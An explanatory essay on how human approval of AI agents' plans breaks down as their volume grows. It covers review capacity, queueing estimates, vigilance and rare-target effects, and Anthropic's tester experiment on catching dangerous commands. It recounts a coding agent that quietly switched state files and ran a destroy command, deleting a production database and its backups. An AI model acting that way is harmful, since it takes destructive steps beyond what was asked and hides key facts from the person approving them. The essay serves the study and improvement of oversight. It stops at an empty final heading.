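# Human review of AI-generated plans: keeping it within people's capacity, and when to hand it to an institution

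## What human approval of an AI plan is supposed to achieve

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out with software tools and using the result to choose the next one. Agents write and run code, answer customers and handle documents. They also make mistakes, some of them hard to undo, so organisations often require a person to approve an agent's actions in advance. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that policymakers, developers and deployers have all come to see human oversight as a priority. Approval works as a safeguard only if the person examines what they approve. Agents can produce proposals faster than anyone can read them, and people can go on approving proposals long after they have stopped examining them.

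*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes how he let an AI agent run a command without realizing what it would delete. Grigorev, a software engineer who runs an online course platform, was moving a website to Amazon's cloud on the night of 26 February 2026 with Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. He was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" of what exists. The state file was on his old computer, so Terraform treated the account as empty and began to create everything again. Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates and delete them. Partway through, the agent proposed running `terraform destroy` instead, saying this would be cleaner because Terraform had created the resources. That "looked logical" to Grigorev, and he did not stop it. He had not noticed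 that the agent had meanwhile unpacked an archive from his old computer and switched to an older state file that described the live course platform. The command deleted the platform's database, including two and a half years of student work, and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff recovered the data a day later.

Grigorev read a proposal, found it reasonable and let it run, though he does not report clicking an "approve" button. He can at least say that he checked whether the sentence made sense.

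Often nobody can tell afterwards what a reviewer checked before approving a plan. In an imaginary hospital group, AI purchasing agents submit 400 plans each working day (all numbers about the group are illustrative). One afternoon an agent proposes to change the supplier of examination gloves, cancel the old order and place a cheaper one. A buyer clicks "approve". Three weeks later a ward that treats patients with latex allergies opens the first box and finds latex gloves. The purchasing system recorded the buyer's name, the time of the click and the word "approved", but not whether she compared the specifications, only the prices, or neither, and she does not remember.

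### Plans, permission prompts and standing rules

A *plan*, such as the glove order, is a set of steps that an AI system proposes to take. A *permission prompt* is a request to approve a single action, such as running a command or sending a file. *Direct sign-off* is a named person's approval of a particular plan or action before it runs. Under a *standing rule*, someone approves a whole class of future plans once, with limits. For example, the hospital group might allow its agents to reorder anything on an agreed list, up to a set price, without asking a buyer.

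Programmers encounter all of these. In the typical case that *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) describes, the agent stops midway through a task and asks to run a command or change the code, and the developer approves or rejects the request. Claude Code used to ask by default before every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It can also present a whole plan for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. The company published those figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, and it acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Rejecting a plan may also just mean asking for a better draft. Still, the large gap suggests that people push back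 more when they are shown a proposal they can form a view about.

By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking for approval. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic regards as essentially equivalent to allowing every command. Rules that broad lack the limits that make a standing rule defensible.

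Agents have since come into use for office work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, mentions Claude Cowork, which does knowledge work for people who are not developers, and Microsoft's Scout, which draws on a worker's chat, email and calendar and coordinates tasks in the background. The action a user is asked to approve may now be an email to a supplier. These prompts may already be disappearing. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that most of its apps would by default use an automated check instead of asking the user about each action.

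In public administration, officials are often asked to approve a recommendation about a person, and their signature turns it into a decision. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tool that assesses university applications, whose output the human overseer can disregard. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) notes that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are writing frameworks for public-sector AI that include human review requirements.

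### Four purposes of approval

The obvious purpose is to catch errors, which for the buyer means spotting the latex. Sterz and colleagues consider risk reduction the main objective of human oversight, but allow that it may have others, such as human autonomy, accountability and liability.

But a plan can be free of errors and still not be what anyone wanted. The hospital group may prefer to stay with a local supplier at a higher price, and approval lets a person make that choice. Developers seem to care a good deal about this. When Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers why they interrupt their agents, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

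A click is a poor way to express a choice, though. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed 115, and recommended that permission systems separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. A refusal may mean "not this command" or "not this whole approach", and current prompts do not distinguish between the two. They also warn that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

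Approval also assigns responsibility, since it identifies who made the decision. Reid and colleagues compare this to a manager answering for her team, and argue that each agent should have an identifiable party who answers for what it does. Sometimes people approve a plan because a statute or the hospital group's own purchasing policy requires it.

The click on the glove order served the last two purposes, because it put a name on record and complied with the policy. If the buyer never opened the specification, it did not serve the first two. It could not have caught the error, and it expressed no choice, because she did not know what the options were. This is *ceremonial approval*, approval that a person gives without doing the examination it is supposed to certify. Spatola warns of something similar, that oversight can become "procedural theater".

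Approving a plan may not even make a person morally responsible for its outcome. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had the power to affect it, knew enough about the situation and were in control of their own conduct. A buyer with no means of learning about the latex does not meet these conditions, even if the purchasing system records her as responsible. An organisation may therefore be wrong to believe that her approval makes her responsible. She may still be legally responsible, and the paper cautions against reading its definition as a legal one.

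### What a meaningful review needs

*Meaningful review* is review by someone who has the time, information, competence and authority to reject the plan, and whose decision depends on its contents. The last condition matters most. If the buyer would have approved the glove order whatever it contained, her review was not meaningful.

Sterz and colleagues arrive at a similar list by way of philosophy, psychology and law. An overseer is effective, they propose, if and only if she has four things:

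- causal power, meaning that she can change the system or its effects
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation and about what would help
- self-control, meaning that she can decide on a course and follow it through, which includes staying attentive
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk.

The paper deliberately leaves competence out of its definition because competence works through the other conditions. A competent person is more likely to have the knowledge and to use the power well. Time pressure is treated as a circumstance that undermines those conditions. The conditions can each be met to different degrees, and the paper does not try to settle how much is enough in a given setting. Someone designing an approval step can work from a plainer list: time, information, competence, authority and a reason to care. If any of these is missing,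 approval becomes a formality, in a way that depends on which one is missing.

When people lack time to review actions, they approve them as fast as they arrive. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents generate, and 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still approved some actions this way, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. These figures are self-reported, and the sample was not representative of developers at large.

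Grigorev had the power to stop the agent and every reason to care about his own database, but he did not know that the state file had changed, and the agent's proposal did not mention it. Prompts often leave out the fact that matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) draws on 290 incident reports and counts 31 in which the user's approval was uninformed, meaning that the prompt showed a command but not its effect on files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

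A reviewer without competence may read every line and still miss the problem. The buyer may know glove prices well but nothing about allergens. According to Mitchell and colleagues, even experts over-rely on AI, especially slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), a software executive describes code from an AI assistant that looked perfectly valid and might have passed a quick review, but would have taken down the company's database because it rested on false assumptions about the system.

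When reviewers lack authority, pressing "reject" does nothing useful. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options" and mention stop buttons that malfunction and workplaces that ignore the overseer's actions by default. If the hospital group's agent resubmits a refused order until some buyer accepts it, the buyers' ability to refuse is a pseudo-option. Reid and colleagues would give reviewers the power to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw the agent's access to tools and undo staged actions.

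Giving reviewers a reason to care is harder. Knowing about the danger does not seem to be enough. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association held after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, though a survey cannot establish the cause. Workplace incentives also discourage close review. Spatola argues that productivity targets and time pressure make it rational for officials to defer to the system. Sterz and colleagues describe a recruiter whose duty to find the best candidates conflicts with the duty to guard against unfair rankings. Accountability can help, because people who expect to explain themselves may pay more attention. But it can backfire if reviewers must file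 a report only when they overrule the system, because that gives them a reason to agree with it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) looks to the design of the job, on the theory that people who find oversight work motivating are more likely to want to do it well.

Even a reviewer who seems to have all five can fall into *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves. Sterz and colleagues point out that this is most likely with systems that work well, since it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when the output is nearly always right. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit becomes entrenched, which psychologists call learned carelessness. As the hospital group's agents get better at ordering gloves, a buyer becomes less likely to notice when they order the wrong ones.

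### Why volume matters

People read at a more or less fixed speed, so a buyer can check about the same number of purchasing plans in an hour whether ten are waiting or four hundred. The number of plans has no similar limit, because an organisation can start another agent in moments, whereas a new buyer takes months to hire and train. If the hospital group doubles its purchasing agents over a weekend, the same buyers face 800 plans on Monday instead of 400. To keep any from waiting, they have to give each plan half the attention they gave each one on Friday.

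This can happen without anyone deciding to lower the standard. Approvals still arrive on time and the record looks the same as before. Reid and colleagues call the condition oversight saturation and warn that it can set in unnoticed, well before any particular failure slips through. It is already familiar in coding. Anthropic writes of prompts that require a developer to make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions in a day, and paid testers in its own experiment stopped fewer dangerous commands as their sessions grew longer. The length of the material to review adds to the burden, as does the number of decisions. According to Mitchell and colleagues, an attentive overseer of a single agent would have to follow its written reasoning, tool choices, plans and exchanges with other components, much of it dense and quick to change.

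Hiring more reviewers increases reading time in proportion to what an organisation spends on them. An organisation with more plans than it can read has four other possible responses, which it can combine. It can limit the number of proposals by slowing its agents down or pausing the less important ones. It can send some plans to a person and leave the rest to a rule or an automated check. It can make each plan easier to judge, for example by showing what a command would change and not just the command. Or it can let an institution make the decision or set the rules for it, as Ben Green has urged in response to evidence that individuals oversee AI systems poorly.

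## Measuring the review load and the reviewers' capacity

Before choosing among these responses, an organisation has to know how many more plans it receives than its reviewers can read. It can find this out in a few weeks by counting the plans that arrive each day, timing careful reviews of a sample, and adding up the hours that reviewers actually spend reviewing. The *review load* is the number of plans multiplied by the time each one needs. *Review capacity* is the number of plans that the available reviewers can examine properly in the same period. *Utilisation* is the review load divided by the reviewing time available. If it is above 100%, some plans will go unread or half-read, however diligent the reviewers are.

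### Counting plans, minutes and hours

Four buyers review the hospital group's 400 plans a day. (The figures that follow are illustrative too.) Calls to suppliers, meetings and other purchasing work leave each buyer five hours a day for reviewing, which gives the four of them 1,200 minutes in total. A careful read takes 12 minutes on average, so they have time for 100 plans. Reading all 400 carefully would take 4,800 minutes, a utilisation of 400%. If the buyers open every plan, they have 3 minutes for each.

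The timing is the easiest part to get wrong. The purchasing system may already log how long each plan stays open on a buyer's screen, but that figure shows how long buyers take now, which may be too short. In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper about measuring the time that AI saves, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief. One checks it against company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. A manager who timed only the second analyst would conclude that a review takes six minutes.

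The hospital group would do better to pick plans at random, take the buyers off the queue for an afternoon, and ask them to check each plan against the product specification, the contract and the stock records. It should use the mean review time rather than the median, because a few very long reviews can take up much of a day but barely affect the median.

To estimate how long a review should take, Lijo treats checking as a search. If a plan contains a defect, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find a defect. If κ is five minutes, a value Lijo uses for illustration, a 12-minute review would find about 91% of defects and a 3-minute review about 45%. Real buyers may not follow this curve, but the group can look for the point at which longer reading stops finding defects.

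The best checking time will also change as the agents do. In Lijo's model it depends on the logarithm of the agents' error rate, so each halving of that rate justifies cutting a review by about three and a half minutes, until checking is no longer worthwhile. The group should repeat the timing whenever it changes its agents or the kind of purchase they handle.

Daily totals can hide a problem with deadlines. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to build, defend and test software, says that effective oversight requires, among other things, allowing more time for a decision than a competent reviewer needs. It suggests comparing the median review time with the time allowed and watching the length of the queue. If a supplier takes orders until two o'clock and the plan arrives at ten to two, the buyer cannot spend 12 minutes reviewing it, even on a quiet day.

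### Why the buyers need slack

A team that can review 100 plans a day will build up a queue if it accepts 100 a day, because plans arrive unevenly and some take longer to read than others. The team could keep up if a plan arrived every three minutes and each took exactly 12 minutes to read. In practice, ten plans arrive together after a stock count, and one of them takes 40 minutes. The buyers cannot use the idle minutes of a quiet morning to read plans that arrive in the afternoon.

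Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, offers a way to estimate how long it gets. In the model known as M/M/4, plans arrive at random at a steady average rate, review times vary randomly around their average (many are short and a few very long), and four reviewers take plans from a single queue. The average wait before a review begins is

W = P × s / (4 × (1 − ρ))

where s is the average review time (12 minutes), ρ is the utilisation written as a fraction, and P is the probability that a new plan finds all four reviewers busy. That probability is

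P = A / (A + B), with A = a⁴ / (24 × (1 − ρ)) and B = 1 + a + a²/2 + a³/6

where a = 4ρ, the average number of reviewers at work. At 80% utilisation a is 3.2 and P is about 0.60, so the average wait is 0.60 × 12 / 0.8, or about 9 minutes. It rises steeply from there:

| Utilisation | Reviews per day | Average wait before review begins | Average number of plans waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 9 minutes | 2 |
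| 95% | 95 | 53 minutes | 17 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.9 hours | 97 |

These waits count only reviewing hours, so 4.9 hours is almost a full day for the buyers. Going from 95 reviews a day to 99 adds about four hours to the average wait. The figures are long-run averages, and at 99% a queue that started empty would take many months to reach its average length. At 100% or above, the formula no longer applies because the queue never reaches a stable length. If 400 plans arrive each day and 100 are reviewed, the backlog grows by 300 a day and reaches 1,500 after the first week.

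The model is only a guide. Waits are longer than it predicts when plans come in bursts, as they will if the agents work overnight and submit everything at eight in the morning, and shorter when reviews all take about the same time. A team of four also needs more slack than a larger team, whose reviewers are less likely to all be busy at once. Twenty reviewers sharing one queue could run at 90% utilisation with an average wait of about three minutes.

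Long queues put pressure on reviewers to skim. While a plan waits, the agent may be unable to continue and a ward may be short of supplies, and someone will eventually call the buyer to ask about the delay. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes the same problem in coding, where frequent approval prompts stall the agent and tire its users, who then often approve everything blindly or turn the prompts off.

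Skimming also looks effective if people measure only the queue. Suppose 95 plans arrive each day and the buyers cut their average review from 12 minutes to 10. By the same formula, the average wait falls from 53 minutes to 7. Wards get their orders sooner and stop calling. Nobody outside the purchasing office can see that each plan received two minutes less attention, and a buyer who still takes 12 minutes looks slow.

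For this reason the hospital group budgets for 80 careful reviews a day instead of 100. The spare time absorbs the 40-minute reviews and the bursts. On this budget, the buyers can't properly read the other 320 of each day's 400 plans. To read all 400 at the same utilisation, the group would need 20 reviewers.

### What happened when one company doubled its output

The best measurements come from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it. By April 2026 the average active developer was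 opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025.

The total number of pull requests grew faster still, to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to about 21%. Because the total had tripled, they still commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, which is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is what one would expect if each reviewer had a fairly fixed amount of attention and approved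 the extra pull requests with little review. It does not prove that reviewers were skimming, because a reviewer can read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment.

Delays also grew. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Waiting times across the whole company fell again in early 2026, but He and colleagues attribute this to changes that bypassed substantive human review, not to faster reviewing.

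Yet the software did not visibly get worse. The merge rate fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, became a slightly smaller share of the total. After merging an AI-written change, developers were busier in general but not disproportionately busy fixing bugs. These results are evidence against a simple account in which human review breaks down and quality collapses soon afterwards.

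It does not show that the lost review was worthless. A merge rate is a weak measure of quality once the company has relaxed the check that a change must pass, and counting reverts misses security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The automated reviewers may also have caught much of what people no longer looked for. He and colleagues claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality. They describe the company as an unusually favourable case, with no limit on spending for AI tools and many new codebases.

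Evidence from open-source software suggests the same about volume but is even harder to interpret on quality. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review, although maintainers can inspect a change without recording it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, find that leading open-source AI projects now produce more code and that people write fewer review comments per line. They argue that the volume of work will overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work that experts cannot follow.

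There is less evidence on how long a review takes. A study by He and colleagues found that AI-labelled pull requests spent about 20% longer between the first human review and the merge than comparable ones by the same author in the same month. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) instead found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, perhaps because they were narrower in scope. Both studies measured elapsed time, which includes hours when nobody was reviewing. The hospital group therefore can't use them to check whether 12 minutes is right, and has to time its own buyers.

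### What the reading costs

*GDPval* (2025), a benchmark that compares AI models with human experts on realistic work tasks, estimates review time itself for professional work outside software. Across 220 tasks, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes ($361) to do the task and 109 minutes ($86) to assess an AI model's attempt. Reviewing took about a quarter as much time and money as doing the work.

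Review time limits how much time AI can save. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark said that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo calculates that if an expert reviews every output, the review alone caps the speed-up from OpenAI's GPT-5 at 3.6 times. The benchmark's own figure, which also includes the time the expert spends redoing failed work, is a speed-up of 1.12 to 1.39 times.

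At the wage those figures imply, about $47 an hour, one 12-minute review of a purchasing plan would cost about $9.50, and reading all 400 would cost about $3,800 a day. Whether that is a lot depends on what the purchases are worth and what the agents cost to run. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. That figure excludes reviewers' time, so it can't be used to work out review's share of the total cost. If an organisation budgets only for the software, it will probably have to take reviewing hours from other work, or the reviews won't get done.

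### Capping the number of plans

The simplest remedy is to stop agents from submitting more plans than people can read. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. Above that load, the organisation must slow or pause agents or add reviewers. To detect overload, it tracks how long plans have been waiting, how many approvals each reviewer gives per hour and how long they spend on each plan, among other signs. They present this as recommended practice, not as the result of a trial.

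The hospital group's cap would be 80 plans a day. Once the agents reached it, the purchasing system would reject further plans until the next morning. A cap of 960 minutes of reading a day would be better, because the people who configure the agents can get around a cap on plans by bundling five orders into one plan. Proposals can grow even when nobody is trying to evade a limit. At He and colleagues' company, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

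The group should also spread submissions over the day. If all 80 plans arrived at eight o'clock, the last would wait nearly four hours. Releasing one every few minutes keeps the queue shorter than the M/M/4 model predicts, and the buyers can then use some of their spare time for urgent orders. Someone has to decide which plans go in first, or routine reorders of printer paper may use up the allowance by mid-morning.

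Under the cap, the agents would submit 320 fewer plans a day. Some of these would be no loss, such as a proposal to change biscuit suppliers to save a few cents. Without the others, staff would have to place orders by hand, or the group would give up savings. Delay can also hurt patients, if a ward runs out of gloves because the order has to wait for the next day's allowance.

The figures from He and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much output a cap would sacrifice in software. Suppose the company had capped pull requests so that the share with a human comment never fell below 39%, and its reviewers had commented on as many as they in fact did. The total could then have grown to only about 1.7 times the baseline, instead of 3.1. The company would have lost nearly half of its eventual output, and nothing in the revert figures suggests that it would have gained much in return. Developers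 can often undo a bad change in minutes, so for much of their work a cap probably isn't worth the lost output.

Lijo proposes a way to make this comparison, the *break-even defect cost*. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, it saves 1,800 minutes per hundred tasks and is worth using only if the average defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. The hospital group can do the same calculation for plans that run unread. If the numbers were similar, a wrong delivery of printer paper, which takes an hour to send back, would fall well below the threshold, while a box of latex gloves that causes a severe allergic reaction would be far above it.

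A cap therefore makes most sense when mistakes are expensive or impossible to undo and the organisation cannot yet tell which plans are likely to contain them. This is often true in the first weeks of using agents, when the hospital group has no record of how they behave. It can start with a low allowance and raise it as it learns which kinds of plan go wrong. Once it can tell which plans are risky, a filter that sends only those to a person will usually waste less of the agents' work than a cap. If the group needs 400 purchases a day, a permanent cap of 80 mostly means that its staff go back to ordering by hand.

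## Why reviewers miss harmful plans as volume grows

If the hospital group doesn't cap the number of plans, a buyer has three minutes to review each one, a quarter of the time a careful review takes. But lack of time is only one reason harmful plans get through. People also miss problems after hours of checking, when problems are rare, and when they trust the system that did the work. A buyer's *detection rate*, the share of harmful plans sent to her that she stops, can therefore be low even when she has few plans to review. Researchers have begun to measure detection rates in people who oversee AI agents, but most evidence about why people miss problems comes from older work on radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

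### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how well people screen an agent's commands. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

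The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default in Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and allowed 6 that a tester had stopped.

It follows that the testers and auto mode stopped 137 of the same commands and both missed 110. If their misses had been unrelated, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. They stopped 6, which suggests that the commands auto mode missed also tended to look harmless to people. The share of commands stopped would have risen by little more than half a percentage point if a tester had reviewed the ones auto mode let through.

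Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tired. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts before the swap, part of the decline may reflect differences between testers. Anthropic does not report how it chose when to make the swap or how many testers were in each group.

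With so many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. A bigger concern is that Anthropic was evaluating its own product and had already made up its mind about it. The software blogger Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic employee telling an audience, before the results came out, that the risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer". The announcement also leaves out how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 89% also may not hold for other kinds of danger. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which presents a rival system, found that several automated checks, including Claude Code's, let many harmful tasks through.

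The figure for people has different problems. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have read less carefully than a developer whose own database is at risk. But they also knew they were in a study, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the study, but users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical.

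The experiment also tested single commands rather than plans, which give a reviewer more to judge. In Anthropic's usage figures, people reject plans far more often than permission prompts. The hospital group's buyers might stop more than 13.6% of harmful plans, because a buyer can understand a glove order more easily than a programmer can understand an unfamiliar command. They might also stop fewer, because the word "latex" may appear only in a specification that nobody opens. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice depends on people paying more attention when they know the stakes are high, which the experiment did not test.

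### What happens when people review finished work

The tasks in a smaller laboratory study were closer to reviewing a plan. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the provided checks in two, and passed them despite a hidden defect in the other two. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions included a warning that passing the checks did not guarantee that the code was correct.

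They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high after a miss as after a success, so asking a buyer whether she is sure about a plan would reveal little about whether she had missed a defect.

Evidence from real work covers a longer period but is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in open-source projects, covering 11,429 reviews. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviewing history, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the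 same months, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient.

Yu and colleagues think reviewers were increasingly approving code out of habit, with less inspection. They acknowledge that the agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their code would be sensible. The fall in comments is consistent with both explanations, because reviewers also write less when they find less to correct. Telling the two apart would require knowing how many of the approved changes were bad.

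### Loss of attention over time

In a classic 1940s experiment on fading attention, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and reporting whenever it made a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour than during it. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and the drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers resembles it.

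Vigilance experiments are an imperfect comparison for reviewing plans. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signal in these experiments appears only briefly, whereas a radiologist can look at an image for as long as she likes. A plan also stays on the screen, so a reviewer whose mind drifts can reread it, provided she notices that it drifted.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search displays in which a target appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. They concluded that people missed the rare targets mainly because their minds wandered. This suggests that lapses of attention also matter when the item stays in view.

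Dissanayake and colleagues report something similar with a coding agent. When a task with a hidden defect came straight after one with a visible failure, participants caught 12 of 24 defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it could easily change in a larger study. If it holds, people may lose the alertness that follows an obvious mistake after just one uneventful task. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, but it assumes this fatigue rather than measuring it in people.

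It is also unclear whether fatigue depends on the number of decisions or the hours spent. A buyer who spends three minutes on each plan takes two and a half hours to review 50, while a developer may face 50 permission prompts in much less time.

### Rare problems are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using an artificial version of baggage screening. Observers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

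The effect also appears among experts at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were positive. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The session also differed from an ordinary working day in other ways, but the study shows that expertise alone does not remove the problem.

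Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to measure what changes when targets become rare. They used signal detection theory, which distinguishes between *sensitivity*, a person's ability to tell targets from non-targets, and the *criterion*, how much evidence the person requires before reporting a target. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it moved the criterion by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift towards answering "nothing there". Small studies found the biggest shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

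The theory can be applied to the hospital group. Suppose that each plan gives a buyer an impression of how suspicious it is, on a scale where harmless plans average 0 and harmful ones average d, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. She stops any plan that scores above a threshold t. The threshold that keeps the total cost of her mistakes lowest is

t = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[ ((1 − p)/p) × (F/M) ]

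where p is the share of plans that are harmful, F is the cost of a *false alarm* (here, stopping a harmless plan) and M is the cost of letting a harmful one through.

Suppose, again for illustration, that d is 2 and one plan in a hundred is harmful, so 4 of the day's 400 plans are harmful. With a threshold of 1, the buyers stop 84% of the harmful plans but also 16% of the harmless ones, about 63 a day. Wards complain, and almost every plan the buyers stop turns out to have been fine. If the buyers treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad, the best threshold is about 3.3. They then stop only about one harmless plan in 2,000, but they catch only 10% of the harmful ones. In total, they make only slightly fewer mistakes than if they approved everything.

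The threshold returns to 1 if letting a harmful plan through is 99 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. That is plausible for latex gloves on an allergy ward but not for printer paper. So requiring more evidence when problems are rare can be rational. It becomes dangerous when the buyers hear about every false alarm the same afternoon but learn about a missed defect three weeks later, or never.

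In laboratory experiments, telling people after every trial whether they were right made the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people expect to find nothing more strongly when they are repeatedly told that nothing was there. They warn that such experiments may overstate the effect in practice, since many real jobs give little immediate feedback.

Besides shifting their criterion, people look at fewer objects when targets are rare and decide sooner that there is nothing to find, according to eye-tracking studies described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. For a buyer, that would mean no longer opening the specification. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) gives a more hopeful explanation, that many misses are hasty answers people correct if given the chance. But Caruso and colleagues found no sign that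 the shift in the criterion depended on whether observers had a time limit.

The average rate of harmful plans can also hide the fact that some kinds of problem are much rarer than others. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches for illegal items by people playing a game. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The hospital group's harmful plans could include duplicate orders, expired contracts and wrong materials. If duplicate orders turn up every day and latex gloves once a year, the buyers may become good at catching the duplicates but still miss the gloves.

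The studies of rare targets all used pictures or other visual displays. Finding a defect in a plan may require comparing two documents, which is a different task from spotting a knife in an X-ray. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command per session, and their results are consistent with the rarity effect. But the company did not vary how common such commands were, so it is unclear how much of the 86% miss rate was due to rarity.

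### Trusting the system's answer

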